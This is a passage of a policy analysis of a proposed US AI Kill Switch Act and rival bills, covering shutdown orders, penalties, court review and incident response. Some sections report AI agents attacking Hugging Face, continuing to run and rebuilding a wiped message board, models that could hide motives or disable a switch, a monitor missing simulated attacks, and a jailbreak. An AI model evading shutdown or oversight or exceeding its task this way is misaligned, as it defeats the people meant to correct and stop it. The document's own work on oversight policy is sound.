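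Even if the attack counted, the bill could not have stopped it. The Secretary can issue an order only to "the covered entity at issue", and nobody knew which company that was until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. An order on 20 July might still have helped, because OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down the last running version of its research model, and government inspectors checking its work might have found it sooner.

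### Whether the June withdrawal would count

Lieu cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as proof that the bill is necessary. He argues that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", without defined thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. That criticism is fair, but the events of June would probably not have met any of the bill's triggers.

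Nobody had interfered with a shutdown, and neither model was known to have concealed anything or caused deaths or large losses. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then did what they asked. Their work may also have been red-teaming, which the bill excludes.

The government could best argue that a jailbroken model pursues the user's goal, which the developer did not intend. On that reading, every successful jailbreak outside a test is a loss of control. If Anthropic is right that no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, the Secretary would have grounds for an order against nearly any widely used model at nearly any time. A court might well reject this reading, because all the bill's examples involve a system acting on its own initiative.

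The China-linked access that reportedly worried officials would not be a covered incident either. The Secretary could identify the account as a risk, and the company would have to be able to suspend it. But the bill does not clearly require the company to suspend the account unless an incident has already occurred.

The administration would therefore probably have used export controls anyway. The bill would not have prevented this, because it does not make the new procedure the government's only way to stop an AI system. An official who found the bill's trigger too narrow, or its reports to Congress inconvenient, could still send a company an "is informed" letter.

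### What defiance would cost

A company that broke the rules, for instance by failing to maintain a shutdown capability, could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation. The maximum is $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. Unlike SB 1047's penalties for developers, these could apply before any harm had occurred or was imminent.

The penalties are severe for a company that only just qualifies. A system with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day. The $2 million fine is more than that, and the $20 million fine is nearly 15 times as much.

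The largest systems could earn more each day than the maximum fine for refusing to turn them off. That fine is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A system that earns $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, leaving its owner about $35 million of each day's revenue after paying the fine.

Comparing the fine with revenue somewhat exaggerates the incentive to refuse, because a company that shuts down a system also saves the cost of running it. If running costs took half the revenue, refusing would be profitable only if the system's revenue exceeded $14.6 billion a year. The company would have less reason to refuse an order to slow a system or disable one feature, because complying would cost it less than a shutdown.

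If a violation has occurred or seems about to, the Secretary can also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". This is a stronger tool than fines because a judge could order the company to comply, and few executives would defy a court as readily as they might pay a fine. But lawsuits take time, and so do fines, which require notice and the opportunity for a hearing. A fine set as a percentage of the system's revenue would be a better deterrent than a fixed sum, because it would grow with the company's incentive to disobey.

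### What the bill leaves out

The most important omission is the power to act before an incident. If CISA learned that a model was about to help someone attack a power grid, the Secretary could not order the company to restrict the model until a covered incident had occurred. The loose definition of loss of control reduces this problem when the AI is misbehaving, since early warning signs, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, already count as incidents. It does not help much with a dangerous flaw that nobody has yet exploited. The graduated framework is meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, but it describes what companies must be able to do and gives the Secretary no power to order them to do it.

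The bill places no duty on compute operators as such. A cloud company like Birch in the hotel example, which runs a model and sells access to it, could be a covered company if it earned $500 million from the model, but Alder, which only rents out servers, could not. The bill would not let officials make Alder cut off a customer running a stolen model. SB 1047 did give the largest compute operators a shutdown duty of their own.

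The bill requires companies to "maintain a technical capability", but it does not require drills or set a time limit for a shutdown. CISA could add both in its rules. The omission matters more because of another clause, under which a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Without a drill requirement, a company that had never tested its switch could receive an order, find that the switch does not work, and argue that it had 30 days to fix the newly discovered defect without penalty. Regular testing would have revealed the defect earlier, but the clause gives companies too little reason to test.

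The bill also does not explain how a system can return to service after a shutdown order. Orders do not expire, and the Secretary does not have to state what the company must fix. The June withdrawal illustrates the problem. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June had been an order under the bill, Anthropic would have had until 5:21 p.m. on 14 June to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have had to decide by 19 June. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build the new classifier, so the deadline to petition would have passed before it had a fix to show. It would then have had to persuade the Secretary informally or go to court by 11 August.

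A court would mainly ask whether the original order was lawful, so court review is a poor way to decide whether a repaired model is safe. The independent review that O'Brien and colleagues suggested would be better, as would a right to petition again whenever the company had new evidence.

### Who supports it, and where it stands

The sponsors' announcement includes endorsements from the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI, the group behind the British data-centre amendment. The Future of Life Institute, which had wanted a tougher SB 1047, also supports the bill. These groups all campaign on AI policy, and none is a frontier developer. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued that companies able to shut down their agents would win customers in riskier markets. Bhargava provides some evidence for this, reporting that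 businesses are already asking AI suppliers for similar controls in their contracts. She also expects some opposition because the controls are expensive to build.

Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The question was about the companies' capability, so the poll is weaker evidence that voters support giving the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a shutdown.

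Support in Congress has grown slowly. As of 19 October, the U.S. House of Representatives record lists 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. In June, Moran had already introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

In August Lieu said the bill had to pass by the end of the year. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not become law before this Congress ends, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

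Lieu will be in a better position to promote it then. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November, and Broadband Breakfast reports that they will control the House from January. A new version would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

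## Objections to a government-ordered shutdown, and the rival bills

Some critics of the AI Kill Switch Act object to requiring an off switch at all. Others accept the switch but do not trust the government with the power to order its use. The second group has more evidence, mostly from how the government treated Anthropic in 2026.

The companies the bill would regulate have said little about it, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position. Anthropic came closest in June, when it called for a fair statutory process. The bill would create a process, though Anthropic might well object to its loose definition of loss of control. OpenAI has instead talked about its own plans. Axios reports that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which it would run itself.

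Trade associations and civil-liberties groups have concentrated on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The federal appeals court opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) lists briefs supporting the company from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and a coalition of industry associations. The case is about military purchasing, so the briefs are only indirect evidence of what these groups would think of a shutdown order.

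### Political misuse

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, warned in its headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a Whim". That overstates the government's power under the bill, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred. But there is good reason to worry about retaliation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one of the Pentagon's two legal actions against Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation".

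A shutdown order could hurt a company much more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Suppose a developer's chief executive criticises the president on Monday, and on Thursday one of the company's agents deletes a customer's database. The Secretary could call this a loss of control and suspend the model. The bill's deadlines for reconsideration would allow the suspension to last a week before the Secretary had to respond. If the model earned $20 billion a year, the developer would lose about $385 million in revenue that week, even if the Secretary then admitted the mistake.

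Lieu replies that a statute would be better than improvising, as officials did in June. That is a good reason to have a statute but a weaker defence of this one, because officials could still use export controls instead of it.

Court review might also protect companies less than it seems to. The bill would send challenges to a federal appeals court in Washington, very probably the D.C. Circuit. In the Anthropic case, that court said the Pentagon deserved "more deference" on national security assessments, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. If the judges deferred similarly to Homeland Security, a company would struggle to overturn an order based on a weak security claim. One remedy would be for orders to expire after a few days unless a judge renewed them. Officials could still act at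 once, but they would soon have to defend the order in court.

### Attackers and impostors

Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a mandatory switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch would not solve that problem and that legislators should focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

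A mandatory shutdown switch could attract attackers. Today, someone who wants to take a model offline has to work out how its developer runs the service. If the law required every large developer to maintain a fast procedure for stopping everything, an attacker would know that the procedure existed and that a few employees could start it.

However, most of this risk already exists. Anthropic took two models offline within about five hours of receiving the June letter, though no statute required it to be able to. An intruder with the same administrative access could have done so too. The bill would not let officials shut models down remotely. A legal duty would also give regulators a reason to check how well a company protects shutdown controls it probably already has.

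Impostors are a more specific problem. The government's first demand in June came by phone, and a skilled fraudster could make a similar call. Anthropic waited several hours for a letter, but a company should be slow to obey a demand it cannot verify. CISA could reduce the delay, probably to minutes, by requiring a secure channel for orders, as the British data-centre amendment would have done, and by having staff confirm each order through a known contact.

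### Hospitals and other services that depend on a model

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would leave the decision to use it with the company. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, raised the medical objection, which was enough to block the request. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

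Under Lieu's bill they would not, because the duty would apply only to companies earning at least $500 million from a system. But a doctor's software may run on a frontier developer's model, and an order to shut down that model would also stop the software. If a hospital uses a model to check 1,200 prescriptions a day for dangerous combinations, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one by hand, losing the model would add 60 hours of work a day, or between seven and eight full shifts. The hospital could not find that many pharmacists overnight, so some patients would wait and some checks would probably be rushed.

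TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about businesses and suggests they keep a backup system ready. Hospitals need a backup even without the bill, since ordinary faults also take models offline.

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) proposes limits on American cutoffs of allied countries, and argues that AI systems supporting essential services such as health care should keep running even during a full cutoff. This exemption works well if the government is worried about who else is using the model. But if the model itself is faulty, the exemption would keep it running where its mistakes could do the most harm.

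Perez uses escalators to show that failing to stop a machine can be as harmful as stopping it wrongly. Pressing an escalator's emergency button unnecessarily can injure riders. But in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station and got caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The risk of injuring riders is a reason to design the emergency stop carefully rather than leave it out.

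### Users outside the United States

After the June withdrawal, the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never quite felt what it was like to be "on the side that actually has to face the kill switch". Earlier that month, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, had said that the Commission's new technology proposals were partly meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

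The US government disputes the description. In a cable dated 16 July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely disable American technology abroad, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). In June, Anthropic and its partners cut off access themselves, though they did so in response to a government order. Who carried out the shutdown would have mattered little to a foreign customer that lost access, such as a bank in Paris.

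According to Chavez, Europe would find it hard to protect itself from a US cutoff. American cloud companies have offered European customers local staff, separate management and, in Microsoft's case, a copy of its code stored in Switzerland. These arrangements can slow a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but a US sanctions order overrides any contract. Even a European-owned service may depend on American chips, software or models.

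If the Secretary used the AI Kill Switch Act to shut down a whole system, Americans would lose it too, so the order would be a poor way to put pressure on any one country. But the bill would also require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. Anthropic lacked a sufficiently selective control in June, and a government could use one to put pressure on an ally. The bill gives the company, not its customers, the right to challenge an order, so a foreign hospital would depend on an American developer to argue its case.

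Chavez proposes that the United States limit its own power by cutting off a trusted partner only for specified reasons, such as theft of model weights or a serious security breach. It would normally give the partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, but would have a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies. If the danger came from a model's capability rather than a particular user, officials would have to choose the narrowest restriction that dealt with it.

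GPS is a partial precedent. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites that could not degrade it. Foreign users could trust that promise because the government was giving up the ability to break it. A shutdown law has to preserve the ability to shut models down, so allies would have to rely on legal limits, which are easier to change than a satellite's design.

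### Whether Homeland Security could judge the danger

Perez argues that an authority with the power to stop a system needs good evidence to use that power well. He therefore proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence companies hold. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would depend heavily on the company's account when deciding whether to issue an order.

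The bill would also give the power to order a shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security, although the government's best-known testers, its in-house AI safety researchers, work at the Commerce Department. Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce secretary, but that may not be enough, since Commerce itself issued the disputed June order.

Lieu compares a shutdown order to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports giving an agency the power to order a shutdown, since few people think a food company should decide alone whether to withdraw contaminated food. But a second laboratory can test the food and will usually get the same result, whereas experts who examined the jailbreak in Fable 5 disagreed with officials about whether it was dangerous.

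Homeland Security would still not need to wait until it has a large staff of AI researchers. In an obvious emergency, such as an agent attacking a power grid, it could act on a company's report or a victim's evidence. For less obvious cases, Congress could require the Commerce testers to publish a finding within a few days, with sensitive details removed, and have the order end if they found no serious danger.

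### Systems that evade a stop

The bill may also fail against the systems it is mainly meant to control. Semafor points out that capable models know people might switch them off and can resist by, for example, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports concern that future models may be able to bypass a switch.

Someone also has to notice the problem before using the switch, and a test by Anthropic suggests that a company might not. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each against an automated monitor. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results do not show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

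The best reply is that a switch does not need to work against every possible system to be worth having. In July, OpenAI's agents kept running mainly because staff did not understand what the agents were doing, and staff could stop the tests once they acted. Perez accepts that engineers have no robust solution to resistance to shutdown, and he recommends several independent ways to stop a system, along with preparations for when they all fail. Legislators should therefore be wary of treating a working switch as proof that a model is safe to release. A company that released a riskier model because it trusted the switch could end up worse off than a more cautious company with no switch.

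### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a kind of control that the Pentagon has treated as a security risk. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, asked Anthropic to relax contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

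Anthropic won most of its claims in California, where Judge Rita Lin called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". But on 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about federal purchases of information technology. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that any person may, among other things, sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

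Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the court could judge the company by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion. It read "manipulate" as covering skilful control of any kind and "deny" as declining to allow something, so neither word depended on motive.

The court gave two main reasons for accepting the Pentagon's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the opinion, worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according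 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Neither reason concerned an off switch, but the majority's definition seems broad enough to cover one. A developer that can shut down a model can stop its customers from using it. If motive is irrelevant, it may not matter that the developer keeps this ability for safety, or even that Congress requires it. Every developer covered by the AI Kill Switch Act could then be a potential supply-chain risk.

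The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because the ruling allows but does not require the Pentagon to exclude such a supplier, and it does not forbid any company from controlling its models. In practice, however, a developer could obey the Act and lose its military contracts as a result, because one part of the government would be demanding a feature that another part could punish the company for having.

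Much of that conflict depends on who can use the switch. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding what the military could do, whereas the Act would let a public official order a stop. If the military ran a copy of a model on its own servers, under a contract that let only military staff shut that copy down, the Pentagon would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill, and someone could still stop the model. The 2018 law encourages such arrangements because it allows exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

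But the AI Kill Switch Act places the duty on the company, so the arrangement might need an exception like the one in SB 1047 for conflicting federal contracts. Congress would also have to decide what happens if Homeland Security orders a model stopped while the military is using it in an operation. The bill does not require Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of War first.

The restrictions trained into a model are harder to reconcile. Every copy of the model has them, so giving the military control of the shutdown switch would not remove them. On this point the Pentagon and Anthropic do disagree about who should decide what the model will do, and a shutdown law would not settle that disagreement.

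Judge Karen Henderson's reading of the 2018 law, in dissent, would remove most of the conflict. She concluded that the law covers deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, which would not include a control that a developer openly maintains because Congress requires it. She also warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is "willing and able" to enforce contract restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The AI Kill Switch Act would make every covered developer able to enforce such restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still unresolved in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

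### What the rival proposals would let anyone stop

Members of Congress and the White House have proposed several other approaches to frontier AI. The table compares who could stop what under each.

| Proposal | Who could stop what | Effect on state laws | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Its main tools are disclosure, audits and incident reports, none of which stops a model | As introduced, it would bar new state duties in those three areas | Not law; sponsor outlined a revision in November |
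| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Reports to the Commerce Department would not themselves stop anything | State reporting duties would continue unless the final text overrode them | Not law; introduced in June |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government could block the release of certain unsafe models | It would override state AI laws | Not law; no text published by mid-September |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | The government could keep a developer from deploying a model outside its testing programme | State reporting laws would probably continue | Not law; sponsors sought a vote in September |
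| White House accord | Each company could stop its own models if it chose | None, because a voluntary pledge cannot override a law | Signed on 29 September |

The **FRONTIER Act** comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would override only state laws less protective than the bill, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new text had followed. Even the original version might have let states require a shutdown capability, since that is not obviously a matter of transparency, audits or incident reporting, but a developer would probably argue otherwise in court.

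The **AI Incident Reporting Act** is by Nathaniel Moran, who also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, compared with 15 days under the AI Kill Switch Act. The department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. The two bills would complement each other fairly well, because an official who can order a shutdown needs to hear about problems quickly. But unless Congress combined them, companies would have to report to two departments on two deadlines.

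**The Senate draft** would go further than either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a legal duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not settled how much power the government would have.

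A power to block releases would not have helped much in either of the summer's incidents. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak only after its release, and the main model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Blocking a release could prevent other dangers, and it disrupts far fewer customers than withdrawing a model already in use. But officials would still need a way to stop models that are dangerous before release or turn out to be dangerous afterward.

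A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor advanced AI systems, and would bar companies from deploying such systems without taking part. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two wrote to congressional leaders in September that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". The programme could supply some of the expertise that Homeland Security lacks, but an official would still need separate authority to stop a model that had passed its tests and then misbehaved.

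The **White House accord** is the least demanding for companies. Its recommendations on internal controls and outside audits could help a company notice a problem sooner, but the company alone would still decide whether to stop a model. The accord also reflects President Trump's opposition to binding rules. Two weeks before signing it, he had called warnings that AI could take over the world a "HOAX", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress should not "smother American innovation".

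Democratic control of the House from January improves the prospects of Lieu's approach there. Lieu has told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going beyond federal standards. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, where a single objection blocked Kennedy's bill even though it left companies in full control of the switch.

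## Whether company shutdown duties can replace a public lead responder

Legislators have argued mostly about who may stop a model, but stopping it is only part of responding to a serious incident. People also have to notice the problem, trace it, protect anyone in danger and decide when the model can run again. Shutdown duties would help companies with some of this work but leave much of it unassigned.

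*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the literature focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention rather than on responding to incidents. The table divides the response into nine jobs. It assumes a duty to be able to shut models down, like those in SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act, and a shutdown order like the one in the Act.

| Job | What a capability duty secures | What a shutdown order adds | What still needs a lead responder |
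|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Very little | Nothing | Collecting warnings from victims and companies |
| Identify the source | At best, a list of the developer's own copies | Nothing, since officials must already know whom to order | Getting companies to compare evidence |
| Decide what to do | Conditions the company sets for itself | A binding public decision about one company | Deciding which company acts first |
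| Stop the system at every firm involved | Copies the developer controls | Legal pressure on the company named in the order | Bringing in firms the law does not cover |
| Warn those affected | Nothing | A notice to the company's own users | Warning everyone else |
| Keep dependent services running | In some versions, a way to cut off one account and spare the rest | Possibly a milder measure than a shutdown | Finding out which services cannot safely stop |
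| Verify the stop | The company's own word | Inspection of that company | Looking for copies elsewhere |
| Allow a restart | Nothing | Nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act | Judging whether the repair works |
| Deal with other governments | Nothing | Nothing | Warning them and asking for help |

The two kinds of law help most in the middle of an incident. They depend on someone having already noticed the danger and knowing which company to call, which was not the case when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

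Deciding how to respond to an incident is also difficult. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to escalate a risk. If a model copies some of its own files to an outside server, one developer might treat it as an emergency and another as a routine bug.

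A stop can fail without anyone noticing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been misusing and wiped the message board the agents had set up there. The agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

It is even harder for outsiders to check that a company has shut down a model. Perez describes a 2021 case in which the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy remains. Barnett and colleagues rate physical inspection of data centres as ready to use. An inspector could confirm that a computing cluster was idle, but only at a site already identified.

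A lead responder would not have to do every job. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to give the people they serve a defined minimum of service when AI fails, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Rules for each industry could set that minimum in advance, so the lead would mainly need to know which organisations could not meet it.

Companies have an advantage over officials when a response must cross borders, because a company can switch off its service worldwide, while a national order may not reach that far. Perez contrasts two rulings involving Google. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order to remove search results worldwide, while the European Union's highest court declined to require this. But a company cannot ask a foreign police force to seize a server, and a foreign government may not trust the company's account of what went wrong.

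### What stopped harmful AI systems in the past

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database also offers some evidence on who stops AI systems in practice. Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 of them to develop the coding questions. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

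In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. This includes cases where the system was stopped afterward. For instance, in 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol, and the mall withdrew its robots within days.

Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents:

- Private organisations decided to stop it in 76, usually by withdrawing a product.
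- Government agencies ordered a stop in 58.
- Courts ordered one in 41.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34.
- A built-in technical mechanism stopped it in 32.

Companies and other private organisations decided on 110 of the stops, and public bodies ordered 99. The numbers are close enough that neither group looks dispensable. The public orders often came from an agency that already regulated the activity. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and a Californian regulator suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. No American agency has comparable authority over frontier models.

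Perez also asked what was missing when nothing stopped the system. In 506 of the 972 incidents, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use. In 126, the means did not exist. In the remaining 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

Very roughly, a duty to build the means of stopping would have addressed 13 per cent of these failures, and new legal authority 52 per cent. In the other 35 per cent, the means or power already existed, but someone had to use it. A law that makes a named person responsible for acting might help in those cases, though that person could also miss the problem or hesitate.

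The pattern is different for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In 35 of the unstopped agentic incidents, something needed to stop the system was missing, and in 30 of those it was the technical means. This supports a duty to be able to shut agents down. However, 15 of the 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots, while only six involved software agents of the kind that frontier models power.

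Perez's figures also imply that in about 47 other agentic incidents a stop was available and nobody used it. These incidents may not mostly involve software agents, since two-thirds of all the agentic incidents involved physical harm, often from vehicles. An unused stop may therefore sometimes mean only that a driver did not take over in time.

The coding was also uncertain. The two models gave the same answer on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models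 had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the coding of five.

The study gives no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps. The split also depends heavily on how the study classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms. It counted them as legal gaps because the law did not require anyone to remove them across borders. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of a reliable filter would move many of the 506 cases into the technical group.

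The database contains only reported incidents, so a company that quietly stops a system before it does harm is unlikely to appear in it. This makes companies look worse than they are. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting attempts to stop it, so the study provides very little evidence about the situation that shutdown laws are mainly meant for.

### Why companies might be enough

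The best argument for relying on companies is that they know their own systems. CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, found in 2025 that expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" and that the government is trying to catch up. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* calls the companies that develop and deploy AI "closest to where risks originate". An engineer who works on a model every day can probably tell a dangerous fault from a harmless one faster than an official working from a summary.

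Companies can also act at once. A company can stop a model on suspicion and apologise to its customers later, but an official may first have to establish that the law's conditions apply. If officials had taken six hours to assemble, hear the evidence and agree on an instruction during the attack on Hugging Face, the agents would by then have been almost halfway to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

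The companies also control the machines, so an employee of the developer or a cloud company will have to carry out most of the six kinds of stop described earlier, whoever leads the response. Putting an official in charge could slow this down, because employees might wait for instructions when they should be acting. Companies might also invest less in their own response because they expect the government to take over.

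There is also a practical argument for starting with a shutdown duty instead of waiting until legislators have designed a complete system of emergency response. Rosenbacke and colleagues studied fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, from the football referee to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others.

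### Why they might not be

A company that stops its model loses revenue and may give evidence to people who want to sue it, so it has reasons to decide that a warning is not serious. Few outsiders can currently contradict that decision. Somani and colleagues found that detecting loss of control depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Even honest staff can misjudge a warning, as OpenAI's did when they let the tests continue in June.

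The objection that companies judge themselves too kindly is a stronger argument for outside inspection than for a lead responder. If that were the only problem, a regulator with good evidence and the power to order a shutdown could mostly solve it.

Shutdown duties cannot easily make up for a developer's lack of power over other companies. Suppose a criminal runs agents on a rented server and uses them to break into the payroll systems of three hospitals. The agents use one developer's model and switch to a rival's when the first developer blocks them. Each hospital sees only its own break-in, the cloud company sees an ordinary customer, and each developer sees part of the agents' instructions. Even with working off switches, these organizations could still fail to stop the attack, because none of them knows its full extent or can make the others share what they know.

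A shutdown order to the first developer would not solve this, nor would separate orders to both developers if they arrived on different days. Someone has to keep checking who else is involved. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some problems to one another and to the authorities. But Perez observes that it sets only the order in which people are told, not the order in which they act, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

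The hospitals also need someone to represent their interests. They have no contract with the criminal's cloud company and may not know which developers to call. After closing the criminal's accounts, the developers have little reason to check whether the nurses received their pay.

Companies could arrange some of this themselves by agreeing in advance to share evidence and answer one another's emergency calls. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how well companies cooperate when nobody can compel them.

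### The volunteers who fought the Conficker worm

The response to the Conficker worm, which had infected millions of computers by early 2009, tested voluntary cooperation under favourable conditions. Infected computers checked a new list of internet addresses each day for instructions. The list had 250 addresses at first, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them to take control. Security researchers worked out how the worm chose the addresses and tried to register or block all of them first.

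The response to the Conficker worm was improvised at first. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, a single company was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense. By February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN and several of the large registries that manage endings such as .com had joined what became the Conficker Working Group. The worm's author then released a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 endings. The group had less than three weeks to organise cooperation in more than 100 countries.

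For *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the Department of Homeland Security, the Rendon Group interviewed 15 of the working group's members. All but one thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. Several credited its lack of hierarchy, which let rival companies work together and adapt quickly. The group's success is hard to measure because nobody knows whether the worm's author intended a major attack. But the group blocked most of the addresses, which was remarkable for volunteers.

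The volunteer effort also had clear weaknesses. Some national registries refused to block addresses without a court order, and Piscitello notes that even a day's delay could hinder a response when the list changed daily. In March the volunteers missed three addresses, and infected computers picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million machines. The volunteers had full-time jobs and struggled to double-check one another's work.

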